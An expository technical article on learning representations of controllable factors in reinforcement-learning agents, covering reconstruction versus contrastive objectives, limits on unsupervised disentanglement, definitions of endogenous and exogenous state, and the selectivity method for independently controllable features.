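# Learning controllable factors as representations in reinforcement-learning agents

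## Agents, actions and learned representations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. It then receives the next observation, usually with a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A colour image of just 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but only half a dozen facts may matter for choosing the next action. Many agents therefore compress each observation into a short vector of learned features, called the representation, and use it to choose their actions. Researchers disagree about what the vector should keep. One family of methods keeps only what the agent's actions can change.

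An agent might control a robot in a room using four actions: left, right, forward and back. A camera high on one wall films the room. The robot can push a box, a gate across the middle of the room opens and shuts by itself, and a screen flickers on the far wall. Each underlying variable of this world is a factor, such as the robot's horizontal position, the box's horizontal position, or whether the gate is open. In the terminology of *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026), the robot and the box are controllable, the gate is uncontrollable but control-relevant because it affects where the robot can go, and the screen is control-irrelevant.

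### States, policies and encoders

The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with the reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. If γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 1 for getting the box past the gate, doing so ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

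The agent in the room never receives the state directly. A single frame does not show how fast the box is sliding or how long the gate has been open, so designers usually give the agent several recent frames or a network with memory. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines the encoder as a learned function from recent observations to a vector, which a second network uses to compute the action. A good encoder for the room might return five numbers: two coordinates for the robot, two for the box, and a 0 or 1 for the gate.

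The encoder is not given those five numbers. Reward can shape what it learns, but rewards are often rare, and an encoder shaped by one task may drop information that the next task needs. For example, if the first task is to drive the robot into a corner, the encoder can ignore the box. Much of the field therefore trains encoders on objectives that need neither the true state nor a reward. In *State Representation Learning for Control*, Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) list what a controller requires of a representation: enough information to choose an action, enough to judge how good the present state is, sensible behaviour in unseen states with similar futures, and few dimensions. They add that several different representations can meet all these requirements.

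### The cost of reconstructing pixels

The oldest objective is reconstruction. An autoencoder pairs the encoder φ with a decoder g that reconstructs the observation o from the representation φ(o), and training reduces the squared error ½‖o − g(φ(o))‖². If the decoder can reconstruct o exactly, the representation retains all the information in o.

The problem is that the error is summed over pixels. If the screen covers 400 pixels of the image and the box covers 16, the screen contributes 25 times as many terms as the box. An encoder that can store only a few numbers may well get a lower error by roughly recording the flicker than by recording the box's position. *StarWM* (2026) states the general rule that the training signal scales with pixel area and not with relevance to the dynamics.

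Two experiments from 2026 support this, one by enlarging the irrelevant part of the image and the other by shrinking the relevant part. Both start from Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model, and that normally trains its encoder by reconstruction. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, removed the decoder, used a contrastive objective instead, and compared the two versions on three simulated-robot tasks for a million steps each. Against plain backgrounds, they performed about equally well. With natural video playing behind the robot, the reconstructing agent made little progress, and the version without a decoder did substantially better on every task. The test was small, with three random seeds per result.

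In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) left the background unchanged and shrank the important objects. They cut a ball to a twelfth of its size in a task where the agent must swing it into a cup, and a pole to a twentieth of its width in a task where the agent must balance it. Their agent, which has no decoder, clearly beat the reconstructing agent across five such tasks but was only competitive on twenty ordinary ones. It trained in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for the same code with a decoder.

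Reconstruction can still work well in some environments. Hauri and Zenke (2026) report in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier agents without reconstruction did worse than Dreamer in Crafter, a survival game, and that their improved version matches Dreamer there but does not exceed it. The case against reconstruction is strongest when irrelevant details fill the image, as in most camera footage of rooms.

### Training without a decoder

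A forward model predicts the next representation from the current one and the action: ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ). If the robot's horizontal position is 3 and the action is "right", the model should return 4. Training compares this prediction with the encoding of the actual next frame and adjusts both the encoder and the model to reduce the error, without reconstructing any pixels.

But the encoder now produces both the forward model's input and its target. If it maps every observation to the same vector c, the forward model can reach zero error by always returning c, even though c contains no information about the robot, the box or anything else. This failure is called collapse, and some working systems are close to it. DreamerPro, another agent without a decoder, prevents collapse by randomly shifting its input images. When Morihira and colleagues removed these shifts, DreamerPro's scores fell nearly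 to those of an agent with no visual objective. However, adding the shifts to R2-Dreamer significantly hurt its performance on the tasks with tiny objects.

An inverse model predicts the action from the representations before and after it: âₜ = g(zₜ, zₜ₊₁). If the robot was at 3 and is now at 4, the action was "right". If the encoder has collapsed, every pair of representations is the same, so the inverse model can only guess, and with four equally frequent actions it is right a quarter of the time. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) therefore adds an inverse model to a forward one, and reports that this addition alone prevents collapse and also biases the representation towards what the agent controls and away from distractors like the screen.

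Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is the average of log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], measured in bits for a base-2 logarithm and nats for a natural one. If the agent in the room picks its four actions equally often, the mutual information between its action and the robot's move on open floor is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each action leads to a different place, so the move reveals the action. In a narrow corridor, "forward" and "back" both run into a wall and leave the robot where it was. The three possible outcomes then have probabilities of a quarter, a quarter and a half, and the mutual information drops to 1.5 bits. The mutual information between the action and the next picture on the screen is zero.

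This quantity is hard to compute in high dimensions, but a workable substitute is a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to distinguish the true pairing from false ones. The encoder and a scoring function receive, say, the current frame, the action and four candidate next frames, of which one really followed and three come from other moments. The loss is −log of the true candidate's share, which is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. If all four scores are equal, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the true frame scores 5 and the others 0, it is about 0.02. A collapsed encoder cannot get below 1.39, because it gives every candidate the same score. The logarithm of the number of candidates minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, so reducing the loss raises the bound.

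Li's derivation shows that this loss is closely related to reconstruction. The reconstruction objective maximises the average of ln p(o | s), the log-probability of the observation given the representation s. Subtracting ln p(o), which the encoder cannot affect, gives the mutual information between observation and representation. The practical gain comes from requiring only the information that distinguishes the true future from the other candidates. However, the loss does not specifically reward encoding things the agent controls. If the screen showed a film whose next frame was easy to predict, the film would help identify the right candidate, so training would encourage the encoder to represent it.

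### Why images alone cannot separate the factors

A representation must arrange information well, in addition to keeping the right information. In a disentangled representation, each learned feature corresponds to one factor, so one number represents the robot's horizontal position and another represents the box's. For some years researchers hoped to learn such representations from unlabelled images alone, mostly by using variational autoencoders (a probabilistic kind of autoencoder) with an added penalty that pushes the features towards statistical independence.

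*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unsupervised learning cannot disentangle independent factors in general. For any two or more independent factors with a joint density, there are infinitely many one-to-one ways to mix them into new variables that each depend on every original factor but together have the same probability distribution as the originals.

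In the room, let a be the robot's horizontal position and b the box's, and suppose that across many photographs the two vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Then u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. One program could draw the room from a and b, while another could start from u and v and convert them back to a and b before drawing. Both would produce the same photographs equally often. No method can determine from the photographs alone which pair is real, so a method that identifies the correct factors in the first world gets them wrong in the second. The proof extends to other distributions by stretching each factor separately into a bell curve, rotating, and then undoing the stretching.

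More data does not help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that the result holds even with infinitely many samples. An assumption could help, because the theorem covers arbitrary worlds with independent factors, and real ones may have structure that a suitable model happens to favour. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets, and scored them against the true factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Some runs scored well, but nobody could identify them without labels. The study also did not find that higher disentanglement scores reliably let a later task be learned from fewer examples, although Locatello and colleagues caution that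 such unreliable models are a poor test of this.

Their conclusion names weak labels, the order of events in time, and interaction as promising solutions. An agent already interacts with its environment. If it presses "right" while the robot is clear of the box, a changes and b stays the same, whereas the remixed coordinates u and v both change. The agent can therefore distinguish the two descriptions by acting, even though they are indistinguishable in photographs. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) had already noted that any invertible remix of an autoencoder's features reconstructs equally well, and proposed pairing each feature with a policy that changes only that feature.

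Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still images alone are not enough to learn what an agent's actions do. For example, an agent might have a button that changes its colour, cycling through red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds produce the same still images, so they can be told apart only from transitions, which consist of an observation, an action and the next observation.

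Recording the actions is still not enough to identify the true factors. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) point out that forward and inverse models can fit a rotated set of factors just as well as the true set. To favour the description in which "right" changes one number over the one in which it changes two, they assume that each action affects only a few factors.

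The available actions must also distinguish the factors. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an object of mass m and charge q, where the actions are experiments that change neither property. One experiment measures the object's weight, which depends only on m, and another measures the force on it in an electric field, which depends only on q. When the experiments are available both separately and together, every minimal representation in their framework separates mass from charge. When the only options are to measure the weight alone or to make both measurements together, (m, m + q) works as well as (m, q), so a minimal representation still isolates the mass but may mix the charge with it.

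## What makes a feature controllable

Whether a set of actions can distinguish two factors depends on which factors the actions affect. A factor is controllable, meaning the agent's actions affect it, if its future distribution depends on what the agent does. In the simplest, one-step version, factor j is controllable in state s if some actions a and a′ give P(s′ⱼ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ⱼ | s, a′). If the robot is on open floor at position 3, "right" takes it to 4 and "left" takes it to 2, so its horizontal position is controllable there. The next picture on the screen has the same probabilities whichever action the agent chooses, so the picture is not controllable there.

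### Three groups of factors

Bastankhah and colleagues split the state into three parts, s = (y, w, e), according to how the transition probabilities factorise:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, wₜ, aₜ) · p(wₜ₊₁ | wₜ) · p(eₜ₊₁ | eₜ)

The action appears only in the term for y, so y is controllable. Both w and e evolve by themselves, but w also appears in the term for y, so it can change what an action does. That makes w uncontrollable but control-relevant. Since e influences only its own future, it is control-irrelevant. In the room, y holds the positions of the robot and the box, w is the gate, and e is the screen.

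The gate determines whether "forward" moves a robot standing in front of it, but no action affects the gate. A shut gate might open with probability 0.1 at each step, whichever of the four actions the robot takes. A factor in w need not change at all. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues give the example of DoorKey, a grid game that places a door at random at the start of each episode and then leaves it there. The agent cannot change the door's location but must know it to get through.

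The equation also requires that neither w nor e depend on y. If the robot could hold the gate open by standing in it, the gate's next state would depend on the robot's position, so the gate would belong in y. So y contains everything that the actions can affect, directly or indirectly. Similarly, if the screen controlled the gate, the screen would belong in w. If instead the screen lights up when the gate opens, the screen's term becomes p(eₜ₊₁ | eₜ, wₜ), and Bastankhah and colleagues show that their results still hold under a mild extra assumption.

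Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, had already made nearly the same division using a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose next value depends on it. An arrow runs from the action to a variable if knowing the action helps predict the variable's next value even when the whole current state is known. The controllable variables are those the action affects, directly or through other variables, over any number of steps. The action-relevant variables are not controllable themselves but affect the controllable ones, directly or indirectly, and all other variables are action-irrelevant. In their example, a robot can open two doors, which are controllable, while an obstacle that may block one of them is action-relevant and a clock on the wall is action-irrelevant. The test requires a list of separate variables,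 and Wang and colleagues note that one of their assumptions may fail for images.

### Endogenous and exogenous state

Much of the literature uses the words "endogenous" and "exogenous" instead, in two senses that disagree about the gate.

The older sense comes from Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. Writing x for the exogenous part of the state and n for the endogenous part, they define an Exogenous State MDP by

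P(n′, x′ | n, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(n′ | n, x, a)

The actions do not affect the exogenous part, but the exogenous part may influence the endogenous part. The motivating case is a mobile-phone network. The controller adjusts the network's parameters, while customers come and go for their own reasons and heavily influence how many users suffer from low bandwidth. The gate is exogenous in the same sense as the customers. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses "exogenous" this way.

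Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced the Exogenous Block MDP, in which the two parts evolve separately:

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

Here, s is the endogenous state and ξ the exogenous state. "Block" means that each observation can come from only one pair (s, ξ), so a perfect encoder could recover both. In their example, an agent with a camera walks along a path beside a pond. Its position is endogenous, and the ducks, the ripples and the changing light are exogenous. Because ξ is not allowed to influence s, the gate has to be part of s. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) explicitly include an obstacle that blocks a robot arm in the endogenous state. They call their definition of "exogenous"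 stricter than the 2018 one.

| Factor | Three-way division | Exogenous State MDP | Exogenous Block MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, box | y (controllable) | endogenous | endogenous |
| Gate | w (uncontrollable, control-relevant) | exogenous | endogenous |
| Screen | e (control-irrelevant) | exogenous | exogenous |

In an Exogenous Block MDP, "endogenous" means control-relevant rather than controllable. The two are easily confused. For example, *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control with visual distractors, describes the endogenous part as the factors that the agent controls, but includes the goal's location, which the agent doesn't control.

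Lamb and colleagues also assume that the endogenous state changes deterministically. Under that assumption, a gate that opens at random cannot be part of s, because it is random, or part of ξ, because it influences s. A gate on a fixed timer can be part of s, provided the observation shows where the timer is in its cycle. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) point out in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that even then the split may not be unique. A screen that alternates between two pictures could belong to either s or ξ, since it is deterministic and ignores the actions. They resolve this by requiring the smallest possible endogenous state. The three-way division needs the same requirement, because its equation would still hold with the screen in y.

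Some methods have only two groups, controllable and uncontrollable, and no place for w. In *CF-JEPA* (2026), the two parts of the representation evolve independently, and the planner uses only the controllable part. The paper reports that this works well for background pixels and noise, but not for things that directly interfere with the task, such as an object that blocks the view of it.

### Control, prediction and reward

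Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much control an agent has over factor j in state s by the mutual information between its action and the factor's next value:

I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s) = H(S′ⱼ | s) − H(S′ⱼ | A, s)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so it measures how unpredictable the factor is. Control is the difference between the two terms. If the screen shows a film whose next frame is certain, both terms are zero, so the film is predictable but not controllable.

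An agent can also have control over a feature that it cannot fully predict. Suppose the robot is just left of the box on a slippery floor. "Right" moves the box one or two cells with equal probability, and the other three actions do not move it. If the agent picks its four actions equally often, the uncertainty about the box's next position is 1.06 bits. Knowing the action reduces this to 0.25 bits, so the agent has 0.81 bits of control over the box's position.

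A factor can be controllable and predictable but still useless. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built such a background for simulated robots. They made 2,500 grids of randomly coloured squares and chose which to display based on the elapsed time (625 possible values) and the agent's last action (sorted into four bins). The agent therefore changes the background at every step, but knowing what it will look like does not help a simulated cheetah to run. Hutson and colleagues compare the background to a dancer's shadow. DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent, learned to reproduce the background accurately but reproduced the cheetah poorly. An encoder that kept every controllable factor would also keep this background.

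A feature's controllability is also separate from its relevance to the reward, and *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses both properties to sort features into four groups. Suppose the agent in the room earns a reward for getting the box past the gate while the screen is green. The box is then controllable and relevant, and the robot's shadow is controllable but irrelevant. The screen's colour is uncontrollable but relevant, and daylight moving across the wall is neither controllable nor relevant.

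In CausalDreamer, a separate network produces each of the four groups from the camera frame. Only the two controllable groups receive the previous action, and only the two reward-relevant groups feed the network that predicts the reward. However, all four networks read the whole frame, which shows where the last action took the robot, so the "uncontrollable" groups can still encode the robot without receiving the action. When Jha and colleagues changed only the background of a scene, most of the resulting change appeared in the two groups that are not reward-relevant. This result supports the division by reward but provides little evidence about the division by control.

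An uncontrollable factor can affect the reward without affecting the best policy. Dietterich and colleagues proved this for rewards that are a sum of two terms, one of which depends only on the exogenous state. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving the box and a separate reward of 1 whenever the screen is green, it can ignore the second reward, since no policy changes it. The result does not cover rewards that depend on a combination of controllable and uncontrollable factors. Wang and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for opening a door when the clock shows 1 pm. The clock is action-irrelevant, but the agent must look at it to know when to act. They accept that their representation cannot support such tasks, which they expect to be relatively uncommon.

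### One step or many

Under the opening definition, a factor is controllable if the present action changes its next value. Under a many-step definition, it is controllable if, for some number of steps k, two policies starting from the same state give it different distributions k steps later. Wang and colleagues' descendants of the action are a many-step notion, and so is y, which must contain everything at the end of a chain of effects. Seitzer and colleagues use a one-step notion and apply it separately in each state.

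The one-step and many-step definitions can disagree about a box that moves only when the robot touches it. If the robot is three cells away, no action moves the box on the next step, so the box is not controllable under the one-step definition. It is controllable under the many-step definition because the robot can walk over and push it. The box is controllable under both once the robot is next to it. If the one-step definition requires only that the action matter in some state, the box is controllable under both definitions even when the robot is three cells away.

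For Seitzer and colleagues, the one-step answer is useful because it identifies when the agent can learn about the object. It describes the situation rather than the action taken, so a robot arm that is beside an object and moves away still counts as in control, since another action would have moved the object. In a simulated pick-and-place task, their measure detected control with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Treating physical contact as the sign of control scored 0.79. They took the correct answers from an estimate of how far the arm can move in one step, which helps to explain the gap, because an arm that is near an object but not touching it may still be able to reach it within the step.

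In Taxi, another grid game, the passenger moves only inside the taxi. While she waits at the kerb, driving the taxi does not move her, so the two definitions disagree there, as they did about the distant box. Once she is in the taxi, every successful move changes both her position and the taxi's. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues therefore let the set of factors that an action affects depend on the current state. Her position is independently controllable over many steps but not over one. No single move changes it alone, but the taxi can drop her three streets away and drive back to where it started, leaving only her position changed.

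An agent cannot move some objects separately, however many steps it takes. Ivashkov and colleagues trained their model on images of moving dots, including a pair that always moved together. One scene had two independently controlled dots, one such pair, and a dot that moved randomly by itself. The five dots have ten coordinates in total, but the agent could move them in only six independent ways, and the learned representation varied significantly in only six directions.

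Delayed effects cause a sharper disagreement. Suppose a button starts a countdown, and a drawer opens when the countdown ends ten steps later. If the state includes the countdown, the drawer's next position depends on the countdown, not on the present action. The drawer is then uncontrollable in every state under the one-step definition, even though the agent can open it by pressing the button. A milder delay is common in robotics, where a motor command may change an arm's velocity immediately but its position only a step later. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues list delayed effects as a limitation of their method, which assumes that an action's immediate effect is visible.

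The number of steps needed is not obvious. Levine and colleagues give an example with four states. At state a, the agent chooses between a long loop, a → b → c → a, and a short one, a → d → a. In the other states, both actions have the same effect. Starting from a, the agent can be at b or d after one step, at c or a after two, and at a, b or d after three. It cannot choose between c and d until the fourth step. Taking the short loop and then starting the long one puts it at c on that step, and the reverse order puts it at d.

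A three-step definition misses the agent's choice between c and d, even though every state in this example is within three steps of every other. Levine and colleagues proved a general bound. Let D be the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. If two states can ever be reached from the same starting state in the same number of steps, this is possible within 2D² + D steps, which is 21 here. The bound cannot be improved by more than a constant multiple. It matters when choosing how far ahead to look in methods that predict the first action from a later state.

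A feature can be correlated with the robot's actions without being controllable over any number of steps. Suppose the screen is red half the time and green half the time, and keeps its colour from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The robot's policy goes left on red and right on green 80% of the time, and does the opposite otherwise. In data from this policy, the next colour is red after 74% of left moves and only 26% of right moves, as if the robot were controlling the screen. But when the screen is already red, it stays red 90% of the time after either move. The screen is uncontrollable under both the one-step and many-step definitions, because both compare different actions from the same state.

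The comparison requires data in which the actions vary. If the policy always went left on red, there would be no right moves on red to compare. Seitzer and colleagues therefore define control under policies that give every action a nonzero probability in every state. They prove that if the action and the factor's next value are independent in a state under one such policy, they are independent in that state under every policy. Lamb and colleagues require instead that the data-collecting policy not depend on the exogenous state, as is true of a uniformly random policy. In experiments by Bastankhah and colleagues, Lamb and colleagues' method learned a representation that still contained noise when the policy depended even partly on that noise.

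Other agents can belong to any of the three groups. Suppose a second robot backs away whenever the first comes within two cells. Its position belongs in y, because it depends on the first robot's position, which the actions control. If the second robot reacts to where the first was on the previous step, its next move is already determined when the agent chooses an action. The one-step definition then fails to capture the influence in any state, but a two-step definition captures it. If the second robot reacts within the same step, both definitions capture the influence. This control can be quite limited, since the agent may be able to drive the second robot back but not draw it forward.

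If the second robot ignored the first but could block its path, it would belong in w with the gate. If it were behind glass, it would belong in e with the screen. Lamb and colleagues tested a case like the robot behind glass, using nine mazes that each contained their own agent. When they trained on one agent's actions, the learned state kept that agent's position and discarded the other mazes. They make the same point about a divided motorway, where the cars beyond the barrier cannot interact with the driver. For driving, *DMC-VB* counts all vehicles, agents and obstacles as endogenous and only the scenery as exogenous. That is reasonable where drivers react to one another, but it would also count the cars beyond the barrier as endogenous.

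## Independently controllable factors: one policy for each feature

An agent that sees only images has no list of factors to test for controllability, so *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the features together with the policies that control them. Each feature has its own policy, and training adjusts both so that the policy changes that feature and as little else as possible. The group developed the idea further in *Independently Controllable Factors* later that year and in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018).

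### From control to factors

The argument has three premises. First, a few factors, such as the positions of the robot and the box, generate the images. Second, for some of these factors, there is a policy the agent can follow that changes only that factor. Third, mixtures of factors, such as the sum and difference of the robot's two coordinates, usually have no such policy. So if training finds a feature that a policy can change without changing the others, it is probably a factor and not a mixture.

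Bengio and colleagues accept that these may look like strong assumptions about the world, but compare them to regularisers, which are preferences added to a learning problem that otherwise has too many solutions. They do not prove that the inference works.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio later proved a version of it in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022). In their setting, each action adds a fixed, unknown amount to a single factor, every factor has such an action, and the learner sees the image before and after each action. The learner looks for an encoder under which each action also adds a fixed amount to a single feature. Under some smoothness conditions, any such encoder recovers the factors up to order, scale and a constant offset.

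The proof first shows that the features must equal Az + c, where z is the vector of true factors, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant. If "right" adds (1, 0) to the robot's position, it adds the first column of A to the features. Only one feature may change, so that column has a single nonzero entry. The same holds for "forward" and the second column, so A can only reorder and rescale the coordinates.

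The learner does not need to know which factor an action changes, but the proof requires an action to have the same effect everywhere. This condition fails if the environment has even one wall.

### The selectivity objective

The 2017 papers measure how far an action changes one feature alone by its selectivity:

sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

Here s and s′ are the images before and after action a, fₖ is feature k, and the sum runs over all features. The expectation averages over the possible next images. Selectivity is 1 if only feature k changes and 0 if feature k stays the same while others change.

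Suppose the robot is at (3, 2) and moves right to (4, 2). A clean encoding uses the coordinates x and y as its two features. The first changes by 1 and the second by 0, so their selectivities are 1 and 0. A mixed encoding uses x + y and x − y as its features. The move changes x + y from 5 to 6 and x − y from 1 to 2. Both change by 1, so each has a selectivity of 0.5.

For any single action, the selectivities of all the features add up to 1, so two policies that always choose the same action have a total selectivity of 1. With the clean encoding, one policy can go right and the other forward, for a total of 2, but with the mixed encoding the total is 1 whichever of the four moves the policies choose.

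The full objective in *Independently Controllable Factors*, which training minimises, is

E[½‖s − g(f(s))‖²] − λ Σₖ E[ Σₐ πₖ(a | s) sel(s, a, k) ]

The first term is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, with f as the encoder and g as the decoder. It makes the representation also capture important factors that are not controllable. The second term rewards selectivity under each policy πₖ, and λ sets its weight. The earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues used log sel instead of sel. The logarithm is minus infinity when an action leaves feature k unchanged, so a policy that gives such an action any probability receives an infinite penalty.

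For each image, training first adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. Then, for each feature, it adjusts the encoder to increase that feature's selectivity and trains its policy with selectivity as the reward, so the agent needs no reward from the environment. If "right" happens to change feature 1 slightly more than feature 2, policy 1 will choose "right" more often, and the encoder will make feature 1 respond more strongly to "right".

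A variant called directed selectivity counts only increases in feature k, by removing the absolute value from the numerator or by replacing negative changes with zero. It is useful when raising a feature requires a different policy than lowering it.

### Experiments on small grids

In the first experiment, the agent moved a 2 × 2 square around a 12 × 12 pixel grid with four actions: up, down, left and right. The network had four features and used directed selectivity. After training, two features tracked the square's horizontal position, one rising to the right and the other to the left, and the remaining two tracked its vertical position in the same way. A plain autoencoder also reconstructed the images properly, but its features did not match the coordinates.

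So the method found the right factors but represented each twice, which also limits the selectivity. A move to the right raises one feature and lowers its opposite, so if both change by the same amount, the directed selectivity is only 0.5.

Bengio and colleagues then tried eight actions, including two identical "down" actions, a diagonal move, and two that changed the square's colour. Each policy converged to a specific action, except the policy for moving down, which could use either of the identical ones. The evidence is limited because the paper shows the policies and selectivities for only one randomly chosen image and does not compare the features with the square's true position and colour.

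A third experiment removed the autoencoder. The images contained two handwritten digits, one odd and one even, and the agent could move each in four directions. Each of the four coordinates had at least one feature that varied almost linearly with it. Training was slower than with the autoencoder, but *Independently Controllable Factors* concludes that selectivity alone can be a strong enough signal.

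This result weakens the objection that the method relies on reconstruction, at least when the agent controls everything that varies. Selectivity discourages collapse because a constant feature adds nothing to the total. But without a decoder, the objective does not reward the encoder for representing a gate that the agent cannot move. Adding a decoder creates the usual problem that large irrelevant areas of the image dominate the error.

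### Objects that move by themselves

The method can tolerate some randomness in how actions affect the environment. In a noisy version of the 12 × 12 grid, the environment sometimes ignored the chosen action and either left the square in place or moved it at random. Training still recovered both coordinates when this happened half the time, although it needed a smaller learning rate. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues object that the method assumes a deterministic or static world, but the claim about determinism is too strong.

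Objects that move by themselves are a more serious problem. Selectivity compares the image after an action with the image before it, not with the image another action would have produced. Suppose a second robot moves one cell left or right by itself at each step, and the encoder represents its position. When the first robot moves right, two features change by 1, so the selectivity of the first robot's position falls from 1 to 0.5. The encoder can restore it to 1 by leaving out the second robot's position.

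Selectivity can also be high for a feature the agent does not control. If the robot walks into a wall while the screen flickers, only the feature that represents the screen changes, so its selectivity is 1. Using signed changes helps if the feature is equally likely to rise or fall, because the changes then cancel out on average. It does not help with a clock, which only moves forward. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' own method, which has no decoder, avoids the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing.

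*Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (Sawada, 2018) tested the selectivity method with moving obstacles. The agent moved a 3 × 3 object in 24 × 24 pixel images while one or more obstacles moved randomly. The network had four features, and the objective added a quarter to the selectivity before taking the logarithm, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

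The features still tracked the agent's object. In the scene with one obstacle, each feature's correlation with its coordinate was between 0.84 and 0.90 in absolute value, and with several obstacles it was at least 0.96. But the obstacles disappeared from the reconstructed images, even though the objective included reconstruction error. The network had only four features, all tied to the agent's moves, so it could encode little else.

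Sawada therefore added a second encoder and decoder for the obstacles and summed the two reconstructed images. The two networks could not reliably separate the agent's object from the obstacles when trained from scratch. Sawada solved this by training the selectivity network alone first, so that it learned to ignore the obstacles. The agent then had to reach a goal, and returned to the start whenever it hit an obstacle. It needed fewer steps with the combined representation than with either a plain autoencoder or the original selectivity method.

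Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, also keep uncontrollable factors, such as the walls in different mazes. Their encoder produces a controllable part and an uncontrollable part. They predict the controllable part from both parts and the action, and the uncontrollable part from only its own previous value. To prevent collapse, they use a contrastive loss instead of reconstruction.

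### Factors that move together

The second premise fails when the agent cannot move a factor alone in the time available. Suppose the robot is at position 3 in a corridor with the box just to its right, at position 4. Pushing right moves both by 1, so the box's position has a selectivity of 0.5. Walking left moves only the robot, so the robot's position can have a selectivity of 1, and the best total for the true factors is 1.5.

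If the gap between the robot and the box replaces the robot's position as a feature, pushing changes only the box's position, since the gap stays at 1, and walking left changes only the gap. Each feature then has a selectivity of 1, for a total of 2. The gap therefore scores better on the objective than the robot's actual position, even though it mixes two factors. Reconstruction cannot correct this, because a decoder can draw the room equally well from either pair of features.

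Longer policies help only partly. If the robot pushes the box and then steps back, only the box ends up in a different place, so the true factors can reach a total of 2, the same as the mixture.

Ahuja and colleagues extended their theorem to actions that change several factors at once. If the actions affect separate blocks of factors, and the learner knows which actions affect the same block, it can recover each block but not the individual factors within it. Overlapping blocks provide more information, and if two blocks share just one factor, the learner can recover that factor. Walking changes the robot's position, and pushing changes the positions of both the robot and the object it pushes, so the shared factor is the robot's position. The selectivity objective does not use this grouping, and it rewards changing one feature at a time even when that is impossible.

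### Policies and factors as vectors

A fixed list of features is also hard to apply when the number of objects varies. If feature 3 represents the box's position, it is unclear what it should represent in a room with no boxes or five. Bengio and colleagues connect this to the binding problem in neuroscience, which is how to represent which properties belong to which object. For example, detectors for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" respond the same way to a red circle with a blue square as to a blue circle with a red square.

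The later papers therefore replace the feature's number k with a vector φ. A network generates φ from the current representation h and some random noise. The policy receives φ as an input and tries to produce the change that φ describes. Thomas and colleagues define the selectivity of φ as

S(h, φ) = E[ log ( A(h′, h, φ) / E[A(h′, h, φ′)] ) ]

where h′ is the representation after the policy has acted, and A measures how well φ matches the change from h to h′. The inner average is over other vectors φ′ that the network could have generated. A high value means that φ describes the change much better than the alternatives do.

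Suppose φ is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the agent acts on the first, changing the representation by (1, 0). One of the paper's choices for A is the inner product of φ with the change, with negative values replaced by zero. A is then 1 for the chosen vector and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.25 and S is log 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is all the information needed to identify which of the four vectors the agent was using. Thomas and colleagues prove that the average of S is a lower bound on the mutual information between φ and h′, given h, which links the method to skill learning.

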